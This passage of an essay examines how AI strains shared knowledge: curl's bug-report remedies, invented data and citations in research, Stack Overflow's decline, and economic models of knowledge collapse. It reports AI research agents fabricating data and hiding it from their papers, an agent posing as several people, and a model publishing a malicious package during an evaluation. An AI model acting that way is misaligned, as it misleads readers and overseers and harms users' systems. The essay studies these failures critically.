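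Software can also reach users without a maintainer's approval. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had published a malicious package during a misconfigured Anthropic evaluation, and that the package had run on 15 systems.

### Who bears the cost of each remedy

Every way of protecting maintainers' attention moves the work or the risk to somebody else.

| Remedy | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on an honest newcomer |
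|---|---|---|
| Ending rewards | Skilled reporters who earned them | Loses a possible reward |
| Deposits or fees | Reporters, and whoever handles the payments | May be unable or unwilling to pay |
| Reputation | People without a record | Starts at the back of the queue |
| Rules on AI use | Contributors who admit to using AI | Must show understanding of the code |
| Demanding a test and a fix | Reporters | Needs more skill, or a good AI tool |
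| Closing submissions | Users, while flaws stay unreported | Has to wait |
| Handling reports in public | Users, while attackers can read about flaws | Can watch and learn |
| Paid support | Companies that use the software | None |

Whether a deposit is fair to honest reporters depends largely on the refund rule. Suppose a project requires $20 per report and returns it only for confirmed vulnerabilities. A reporter who is right 15% of the time loses an average of $17 per report, and one who is right 5% of the time loses $19, so the deposit barely distinguishes between them. If the project instead refunds reports of any real problem, a reporter as accurate as the OSS-Scanner scan, which found 41 real problems in 45 findings, loses about $1.80 per report on average, while someone who invents every report loses the full $20. But the maintainers would then have to rule on every refund and argue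 with reporters who were refused one.

Curl has so far decided against charging people to submit reports. Stenberg expects trouble with international payments and disputed charges, and thinks a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. He allows that curl may need one later.

Reputation works best where the same people keep coming back. Most reports to curl come from people who have never sent it anything before, often under pseudonyms, so a strict reputation rule would turn away most of the people who find its flaws. HackerOne's reputation system was not enough to keep out the bad reports of 2025. A minimum account age would stop newly created identities, but it would also make honest newcomers wait, and a patient attacker could create accounts in advance. AISI's case also suggests that maintainers should ignore how many unknown accounts support a change.

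As with bots on Wikimedia's sites, rules on AI use fall hardest on those who tell the truth. MJ Rathbun was easy to identify as an agent and had its code refused, whereas the agent in AISI's test posed as several people. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change, which is better than a declaration alone because a maintainer can ask questions. But a contributor could pass the questions to a chatbot, and the maintainer has to spend time on the answers.

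Curl's maintainers don't mind how a reporter found a flaw. Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a script that reproduces the flaw, and if possible a fix. Without the script, the maintainers have to write one themselves. AI tools can now produce scripts and fixes, so the requirement won't keep many people out, but it still moves work from the maintainers to the reporter. It would be kinder to treat the fix as optional for beginners, as Stenberg more or less does when he says that even an imperfect fix helps.

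Curl took the bluntest measure in July 2026, when it stopped accepting security reports until 3 August. It had been receiving more than one a day, so the closure postponed at least 33 reports, assuming everyone waited to submit them. The maintainers got a rest and delayed their next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers could keep looking for vulnerabilities during the closure. Customers with paid support contracts could still report problems, so the risk fell mainly on other users.

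On 26 October, curl began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. The maintainers expect the change to spread the work over more people, but not to reduce the work on each report. It gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, which the maintainers accept because the flaws are minor. The change relies on outsiders to do useful work, and free-riding may limit how many do.

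Only paid support increases the attention that maintainers can give. Stenberg would like more of the companies that build curl into their products to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers. The companies that benefit from the software would bear the cost, and newcomers would face no new requirements. But this is the one remedy that maintainers can't introduce by themselves, because a company gets the same code whether or not it pays. Stenberg expects no significant change and thinks curl will have to deal with the flood of reports on its own.

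## Machine-written research and the scientific literature

A referee who doubts a scientific paper usually has only the paper itself as evidence, whereas a software maintainer can check a bug report by asking for a script and running it. Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from hypothesis to manuscript, and many researchers use language models for part of the work. Researchers have caught the autonomous systems reporting results from made-up data, and have found thousands of references to nonexistent works in papers that people submitted under their own names.

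### Two automated researchers

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle so that the task could not have been in the underlying language models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines which rows to accept. Each system had to develop a program that learned the rule from labelled examples, measure the program's accuracy on a separate test set, and write a paper about it.

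In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, because it would disagree with every flipped label. A much higher score meant something had gone wrong.

Neither system trained its program on the test data, which was the fault the researchers were looking for. But in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 made up its own data or used only part of what it had received. In four of those five runs it reported an accuracy of 97% or more, which was impossible because accuracy on the real test set could not exceed 70%. Agent Laboratory also made up data or used only part of it in 2 of 20 runs, and did not disclose this in either paper. In one of these runs it invented a dataset, to save time according to its logs, and reported an accuracy of 66%. Because that score was below the 70% ceiling, it would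 not have revealed the problem on its own.

Luo and colleagues also tested for the habit of running many trials and reporting the one with the best test score. This inflates results, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Researchers are supposed to choose between trials using a separate validation set and look at the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished trials, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and recorded which one it selected. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the validation scores unchanged. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choice both times.

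| System | Chose the best-validated trial | After reversal | Chose the worst-validated trial | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Each percentage is based on 200 choices. The percentages show that test scores influenced the selection, especially in The AI Scientist v2, but they don't measure how many finished papers contained a lucky result.

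### Deception or careless optimisation

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, and some of the faults did not make the results look better. They gave the systems a choice of two equally valid measures of accuracy. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the flipped labels made that measure look worse. According to its logs, it chose the measure while planning, before it had any results. When it had to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, it chose the first four 82% of the time.

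When the AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each benchmark, it chose from the easiest group 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it could not. Most of its changes to the data also raised its reported accuracy. Luo and colleagues blame internal feedback that rewards good performance without enforcing the agreed procedure.

"Careless optimisation" seems the right description, since nothing suggests that either system took account of what readers would believe. Still, a system that keeps flattering results and omits how it got them misleads readers as a deceiver would, and more reliably than one that makes random mistakes. It may also mislead the person who submits the paper. When Shah presented the work in May 2026, the report reposted by Library Learning Space (2026) warned that authors might not know about such faults in their own AI-assisted studies. Samuel Schmidgall,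 who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the findings deserved serious attention and that such tools already carry many disclaimers, according to Jones (2026) in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, a Chinese version of a *Science* news story.

The faults are hard to detect from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model check 200 projects, half of them sound, for each of four faults. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the project's logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, so the researchers want journals to require both. But even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would actually have one.

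The study covers only two systems and one field, and newer models may behave differently.

### Counting references that do not exist

Invented references are much easier to detect than invented data, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed), and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

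Researchers searched for each cited title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles had always failed to match because of garbled formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers subtracted the failure rate from before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the remaining unmatched titles made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the invented references in August were in PubMed Central, where papers have already passed peer review.

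Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found a much lower rate in an audit published in *The Lancet*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The gap between the audits is clearer when both are expressed as invented references per paper. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out at about one for every seven papers. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in late 2025 (about one for every 195), according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

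The methods probably explain much of this 27-fold difference. Topaz's team checked references one at a time and called a reference fabricated only if it appeared in none of several databases. They also verified only 97.1 million references, while *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the size of their collection as 125.6 million, so they may have missed some fabricated references among the rest. Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in unmatched titles since 2022, so their total would be too high if researchers increasingly cited sources that databases don't cover. They consider their figure a lower bound, but it seems safer to assume that the true number lies between the two teams' figures. Both teams found the steepest rise from mid-2024.

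Smaller audits show how much human checking it takes to identify invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in the computing education literature and confirmed only 30 as invented. Confirmed cases at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

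Zhao and colleagues found that the invented references come from many authors rather than a few cheats. Most affected papers contain only a small share of them, among many real ones. Authors most likely ask a model for sources and don't check them all. These errors are careless but honest, in the sense used for contributors to an encyclopedia.

### Machine-written reviews and papers

Referees use language models too. The detection company Pangram estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this estimate but notes that it has not been peer-reviewed.

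Pangram's labels have some independent support. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a search of authors' comments found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews, although some authors may have run a detector before complaining. Earlier work found almost no false alarms on ICLR reviews from 2022.

Reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished are harder to classify. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly classes about 3% of them as fully AI-generated. Even if all the other ICLR reviews had been polished this way, a 3% error rate would only lower the estimate of fully AI-generated reviews from 21% to about 19%.

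But another detector gives a very different answer. On reviews of about 600 ICLR papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares its own method with Pangram's:

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Polished by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews. They differ mainly over how much a model must contribute before a review counts as machine-written, and nobody knows the true labels. The threshold matters because a referee who reads the paper and gets help with the English is doing the job, while one who pastes the paper into a chatbot is free-riding on the other referees.

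Estimates for papers have the same problem. The best-documented case is the position paper track of the NeurIPS 2026 conference, for papers that argue for an opinion. Its organisers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for substantial AI use. The share is probably lower elsewhere, because an essay is easier to generate than an experiment.

### The load on moderators and referees

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Gault (2026) reports. The monthly number took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. arXiv's staff attribute much of the recent growth to AI tools, which make it easy to produce papers of narrow scope or to split one study into several.

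Volunteer moderators check these submissions before they appear. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. Reviewing for conferences takes even more labour. ICLR 2026 had 19,490 submissions, which would need more than 58,000 reviews at three per paper. Given that load, it isn't surprising that some referees hand their reviews to a model.

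Each paper may also take longer to judge. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that more complex writing goes with better research in papers written without AI help, but often disguises weak work in AI-assisted papers. It uses later publication in a journal as a rough measure of quality. Referees who used to make a quick first judgement from the prose now have to examine the science or fall back on the reputation of the author's university. Relying on reputation is quicker, but it penalises unknown researchers with good results.

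### How a false reference comes to look real

Most invented references survive both preprint moderation and journal publication. In 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, Zhao and colleagues found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderation therefore stops some invented references, but an estimated 78.8% still got through. When the researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

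Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even if it cannot find the works themselves, so someone who checks an invented title there may find an entry and conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their own method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so it would count an invented reference as real if enough authors had copied it.

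A quick check of a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier for a publication, can also mislead. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references and supplied DOIs for 33 of them. Of these, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a program that tests only whether the link works would accept them.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected. HealthDay quotes him as saying that other papers already cite some of the invented works. Language models may also learn from them.

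A wholly false paper can do more harm than a false reference, because other researchers may use its data. The clearest evidence comes from paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers and were already active before language models were common. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* reports that 17 of 299 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, cited paper-mill articles at least three times. A US federal rule of January 2023, which added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attack, cites one of those 17 reviews. The rule may still be correct, because the review also drew on genuine studies. Retraction does not reliably stop the spread of false papers. In *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology*, about half of the citations to a group of fake papers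 came after the journal had retracted them.

### Bans, endorsements and quotas

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year.

| Date | Change at arXiv |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Stops accepting review articles and position papers in computer science |
| January 2026 | Requires new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address used to be enough |
| May 2026 | Bans authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output |
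| October 2026 | Limits each author to two submissions a month and three active at once |

Submissions in September 2026 were still nearly double those of two years earlier, so the first three changes did not stop the growth, though they may have slowed it. The count includes papers that moderators later rejected. It is too early to judge the October limit.

After the one-year ban, an author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a chatbot's comment left in the text. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator must flag the case, a section chair must confirm it, and the author can appeal. These safeguards protect honest authors but take time, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv posted 3,353 invented references in August 2025 alone. Research-integrity experts in Times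 Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that anyone could police the rule at that scale.

Like Wikipedia's rule on speedy deletion, the ban mainly catches careless authors. It will probably miss real references that don't support the claims they are cited for, which Zhao and colleagues think are more common than invented references and much harder to detect.

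The quota, by contrast, protects moderators' time from the few authors who send in many papers, whatever the papers contain. It will probably do little about invented references, which are spread thinly over many papers. The authors who cite them also tend to be inexperienced. Those on arXiv had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Few of them are likely to submit more than two papers a month, and a group that writes more could take turns as the submitting author.

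Conferences have relied more on detectors. The NeurIPS organisers used Pangram to check each position paper in short passages, and acted only when it flagged a large share of the passages. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of polished passages at random, it will almost never flag half of a long paper by mistake. But the errors may not be random, because an author whose style resembles a model's could trigger the detector on every page. The organisers therefore also considered authors' declarations and submission patterns. Retraction Watch notes that another conference used watermarks to catch forbidden AI use in hundreds of reviews.

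### Enclosure without fences

Between about 1600 and 1800, in a process historians call enclosure, wealthy English landowners turned common land into private property, and villagers lost their rights to graze animals and gather firewood there. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that enclosure was the real tragedy of the English commons, rather than the collapse from overuse that Hardin's theory would suggest. Williams also argues that AI makes something similar possible for science.

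Scientists mostly choose their own problems and add their results to a literature that others can build on. They rely on peer review to decide which contributions to accept. AI companies train models on this literature and hope to earn trillions of dollars from them. Williams estimates that the people who wrote the training material have received only low billions in return, mostly from one settlement of about $1.5 billion over books. Floods of poor papers also overwhelm peer review and discourage reviewers. Williams thinks this damage may matter even more than the transfer of wealth, because the historical enclosure of common land also destroyed the community that had looked after it.

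The comparison with enclosure is weak because villagers could not graze animals in a fenced field, but anyone who could read a paper before a company trained a model on it can still read it afterwards. Williams concedes that, in a narrow sense, AI leaves the existing commons untouched. AI has also added to it, for example with new mathematical results. Williams replies that the companies sell these tools for profit, whereas research is mostly not done for profit. That is a fair complaint about who benefits, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost access, so what has happened so far is closer to exploitation than to enclosure.

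Enclosure could still happen indirectly. If the literature became so large and unreliable that researchers needed a commercial model to find the sound papers, they would have to pay to make practical use of papers that are themselves free. According to Williams, commercial publishers have similarly tried to make themselves indispensable to as much of the research process as possible. Whether this happens with AI depends largely on whether free tools can do the same job, and Williams treats it as an open political question.

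AI tools also help honest researchers. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 21.36 million abstracts and concluded that the tools may help non-native English speakers meet the demands of English-language journals. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, which argues for the company's own kind of product, presents research agents as a way to cope with the growing amount that scientists must learn before they can contribute.

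Higher output is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because a count of papers includes careless work as well as careful work. On arXiv, the output of authors who cite invented references had grown 1.93 times as much by 2025 as that of comparable authors.

Williams's point about the community would hold even if all the extra work were sound, because referees would still have more papers to check. Curl's maintainers found the same when the reports they received improved. DeepMind itself writes of a "new validation bottleneck in science". AI tools may ease it by checking references and code, although Luo and colleagues' checker made too many false accusations to be used on its own.

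Any weakening of the community would be better measured by the share of invited referees who decline, or by the number of arXiv moderators who leave and how long it takes to replace them, than by the number of submissions. Submissions can't show whether the community is weakening when they are rising, because people may keep writing papers after they stop reviewing them.

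## Stack Overflow and the withdrawal of human contributors

Scientists keep submitting papers because their careers depend on it, but programmers have much less reason to post on Stack Overflow now that a chatbot will answer their questions in private. New questions on the site have fallen by more than 99% from their peak, though AI explains only part of the decline.

### The first six months of ChatGPT

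OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months, the number of questions and answers posted on Stack Overflow each week fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. The site had already been losing posts for years, so to find out how much of the new loss was due to ChatGPT, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two of them, Mathematics and Math Overflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. The other two are programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

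The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. They fitted this equation to weekly data:

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for large differences in size between sites. The week effect removes anything that affected all five sites at once, such as a holiday. β then measures the change specific to Stack Overflow after the release. The estimate was −0.163, which means 15% fewer posts on average over the six months. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT, and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

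The unadjusted fall was about a third. On these round figures, Stack Overflow would have lost roughly 11% of its posts even without ChatGPT.

The method only works if activity on Stack Overflow would otherwise have followed the same trend as activity on the other sites. It had done so before ChatGPT's release, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend or used data going back to 2019. They consider 25% a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. The estimated fall in questions alone is about 10%, and it could more easily be due to chance.

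### Whose posts disappeared

ChatGPT seems to have replaced good and bad posts alike, which makes the loss of a quarter of the posts more serious than if only the dull ones had disappeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues judged quality by readers' votes, counted five weeks after each post. The share of badly rated questions did not fall, and the number of votes per post did not change.

ChatGPT also drew away the experienced users the site depends on. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, while posts by people who had posted between one and 100 times before fell by more than 20%, and posts by those with over 100 fell by about 15%. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. The researchers suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit, in which case the decline would reinforce itself. Another study, by Burtch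 and others, found a similar overall fall of about 20% within 15 weeks but a sharp drop among new users, so it remains unclear which group left first.

Readers vote for questions they like, so votes don't measure how hard a question was. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. Novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, around the release of ChatGPT. This makes sense if people kept posting problems that nobody had documented, since a chatbot had little to draw on for those.

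The site has since shrunk so much that this increase looks large. It received 1,442 questions in total in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

### An older decline

The weekly counts in the table include answers but the monthly counts do not, so the two cannot be compared directly.

| Date | New material |
|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Over 200,000 questions a month |
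| 2016 | About 110,000 posts a week |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | About 60,000 posts a week |
| May 2024 | About 30,000 posts a week |
| December 2025 | 3,862 questions in the month |
| July 2026 | 1,442 questions in the month |

The weekly figures come from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, and those for 2014 and December 2025 from Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*.

This decline began around 2014, so ChatGPT cannot have caused its early part, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also separates the long decline from the later arrival of generative AI. One common explanation is moderation. Many users complain of hostile moderators, and the site's policy of keeping only a limited number of "high-quality" questions makes it hard to attract newcomers, according to *Stack Overflow in freefall*, Briefly's digest of a Techzine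 article.

Complaints like these explain a slow decline better than a sudden one. They also don't explain why activity fell more after November 2022 for Python, JavaScript and other languages with a lot of public code, which ChatGPT had been trained on. Moderation is presumably no harsher for those languages than for others. Still, the two causes probably reinforce each other, because someone whose question a moderator has just closed has more reason to try a chatbot.

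Nobody has a comparable estimate for the years since. Chatbots have spread in Russia and China and become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer show what would have happened without chatbots. AI may well have caused most of the later fall in questions, as 84% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they used AI tools or planned to. But the loss of most of the site's answerers would also have reduced the number of questions.

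Stack Overflow still has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land, which notes that the number of new questions does not measure readership. But people have nearly stopped adding public answers, which matters most for tools newer than the existing answers.

Many of the missing exchanges now happen in private conversations, whose records belong to AI companies. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that the company with the most users could learn from these conversations while its competitors run short of open data. This is closer to enclosure than anything that has happened to the scientific literature, because the new knowledge never becomes public.

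### Learning for oneself and for everyone

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) provides an economic model of this process. Each person in the model makes a decision that depends on two facts. One is general and the same for everybody, such as how financial markets work, and the other is specific to that person, such as how much risk they can take. People guess at both, and a guess succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth. Knowing one's own case is useless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who records every symptom but doesn't understand the disease cannot treat it.

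A person who makes an effort to learn gains both a private benefit and general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug, for example, fixes their own system and also learns something that would help others. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is tiny, but the community pools them all.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is high when guesses tend to fall close to the truth. X is the precision of the general knowledge that everyone shares, and Y is the precision of what a person knows about their own case. G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that each guess succeeds. Somebody who makes an effort e can expect

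payoff = A × G(X) + B × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α

Here A is the value of general knowledge alone, B is the extra value of getting both facts right, and the last term is what the effort takes out of the person. Effort and AI advice both add to knowledge of one's own case:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ

The first term is what people know without trying, λ_I is how much they learn from a unit of effort, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

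1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + λ_G × I × e) + Σ²

The I members of the community add λ_G × I × e to the common stock of knowledge by learning. Σ² is the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. The equation has no term for AI advice because, in the basic model, an AI tells people about their own cases and adds nothing to the common stock.

One person among many cannot noticeably change X, so people choose their effort only for what it adds to Y. They stop where a little more effort would take more out of them than it gives back:

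B × G(X) × λ_I × g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The function g(Y) is the gain from a little more precision, and it shrinks as Y grows. Good AI advice therefore makes effort less worthwhile because it leaves people little to find out, but a large stock of general knowledge has the opposite effect because people can put what they learn to better use.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

The table shows where the equations settle in the long run for AI advice of different quality. In this example, α is 2, the payoff comes entirely from getting both facts right (A = 0, B = 1), σ² and λ_I are 1, Σ² is 0.25, and λ_G × I is 100. These values are chosen for convenience and are not estimates.

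| Chance that AI advice alone is close enough | Effort | Right about the general fact | Right about own case | Right about both | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.189 | 93% | 72% | 68% | 0.66 |
| 84% | 0.044 | 89% | 92% | 82% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.012 | 80% | 97% | 78% | 0.78 |
| 99.5% | 0.001 | 53% | 99.7% | 53% | 0.53 |

The 84% AI helps people a great deal. They make less than a quarter of the effort they would make without AI, know much more about their own cases, and lose little general knowledge. Going from 84% to 95% raises their knowledge of their own cases by only five percentage points and lowers their general knowledge by nine. With the best AI, people know almost everything about their own cases but are wrong about the general fact nearly half the time, which leaves them worse off than with no AI.

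As on Hardin's pasture, each person does better by taking the advice, and loses only because everybody else takes it too.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Under a mild condition on how much people know without trying, the long-run payoff rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls.

### The condition for collapse

Whether general knowledge can vanish depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning becomes less worthwhile. The model measures this by the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Society can get stuck in a collapse only if the elasticity is above 4, which is a strong response. At exactly 4, a 10% smaller reward would cut effort by about a third.

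The threshold of 4 comes from what happens when little general knowledge is left. The effort needed to maintain a small stock X is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 6, a stock a hundredth of the size needs a ten-thousandth of the effort but gets only a millionth, so it keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is below 4, effort falls more slowly than the need for it, and a small stock recovers.

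When the elasticity is above 4, a community therefore keeps a high level of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, and eventually loses all of it if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and if the AI is accurate enough, the community loses its general knowledge wherever it starts. Suppose the elasticity is 5 and pooling is a thousand times as effective as in the table, with the other values unchanged. Without AI, people are right about the general fact 95% of the time. This falls to about half the time as the AI's accuracy approaches 65%. If the AI is any more accurate than that, the community eventually loses all its general knowledge.

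People can be worse off even when this condition isn't met. The table above uses an elasticity of 1, which is far too low for a trap, and very accurate AI still does harm. Evidence that people keep up their effort reasonably well would therefore rule out the trap but not the harm. In professions with compulsory training, for example, AI should erode shared knowledge without eliminating it, according to the Stone Center's research summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

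Stack Overflow fits the model only in part. People ask questions there to meet a private need, and create something public as a by-product, as in the model. But they answer strangers' questions for recognition or out of interest, and the model doesn't include those motives. AI advice reduces them only indirectly, by reducing the audience.

### What people do with the time they save

In July 2026, Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi published *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, an appraisal of the model. Their most interesting objection is that people may put the effort AI saves them into other work. A programmer who no longer spends an afternoon on a bug might spend it writing documentation or working on a harder problem that nobody has solved in public. If people regularly did this, AI could increase public knowledge, and Kallel and El Louadi say the model's central mechanism would then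 fail outright.

There is little evidence that people share what they gain from AI. Field studies show that customer-support agents and office writers work faster with it, but those gains are private. The Stack Overflow figures are also limited, because they show less activity on one site but not whether people moved the same discussions to company wikis or private chats. People outside a company would be unable to read discussions that moved to its internal wiki.

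The equations allow a rough estimate of how much reuse would be enough. In the worst row of the table, people have given up almost all of their effort of 0.189. If they put 5% of it into general knowledge, they would be right about the general fact 79% of the time instead of 53%, and their payoff would rise from 0.53 to about 0.79, because the first contributions to a depleted stock are very valuable. At least with these values, the objection is stronger than Kallel and El Louadi claim. But somebody would still need a reason to make that effort, since nobody in the model gains by contributing for others' sake.

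The same arithmetic applies if machines make the contribution. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an AI system that has added to public knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI supplies a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. They hold the machines' contribution constant while the advice improves, but in practice both may well improve together. With the 99.5% AI, a machine contribution only about a twentieth as large as people's contribution without AI would bring the payoff to 0.80. General knowledge would still be lower than without AI, but people would be better off.

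Another critic, Robbins, objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that every generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. A few older people who kept learning and teaching regardless of AI would act much like the machines' fixed contribution and prevent a complete collapse.

Some of Kallel and El Louadi's other points apply only to their own simplified version of the model, not to the original. They define elasticity by how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, but the threshold of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward, so measuring one would not determine the other. They also treat a gradual decline in the quality of AI advice as the most distinctive prediction. In the original equations, the advice's accuracy stays constant, but people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

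Their call for measurements is more convincing. Companies introduce AI tools to different teams at different times, so researchers could compare how much each team publishes before and after it gets the tools. The measure would need to cover several kinds of public contribution, including documentation and open-source code, or it would miss the reuse of effort it is meant to detect. It would also need to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop entirely.

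### News that nobody visits

News depends on readers in a more direct way, because their visits pay for the reporting. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model what happens when people get the news from an AI summary instead. Publishers in the model earn advertising money in proportion to the time people spend on their sites. A share λ of the time that people spend on news goes to AI systems and other intermediaries, and publishers earn nothing from it. If all the news is true, the amount that publishers produce is

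new reporting = [(1 − λ) × v / c]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here v is the value of new information to readers, c is what it takes to produce, and ε and σ describe how quickly costs and readers' interest grow with the amount of news. Old news loses relevance at a constant rate, so publishers have to keep replacing it.

A larger λ always means less reporting, but how much less depends on how v and c change as information becomes scarcer. Scarcity initially encourages reporting because each new report is worth more, but it eventually makes reporting harder because reporters need information to work from. With the values in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's graphs, doubling λ from 20% to 40% reduces the stock of information by about 19%. Once λ passes roughly 50%, reporting cannot sustain itself and the stock falls to zero. They chose these values for illustration, so the 50% threshold is not a forecast.

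Careful readers still check the sources AI systems draw on because the systems make errors, and this gives those sites some protection for now. As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, more reliable AI is a greater threat to its sources.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet then let publishers lie. A share ω of readers can recognise lies and ignore them. A lie takes only a fraction θ of what a true report takes to produce. If both kinds of reader value information equally, the share of lies in new material is

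share of lies = 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

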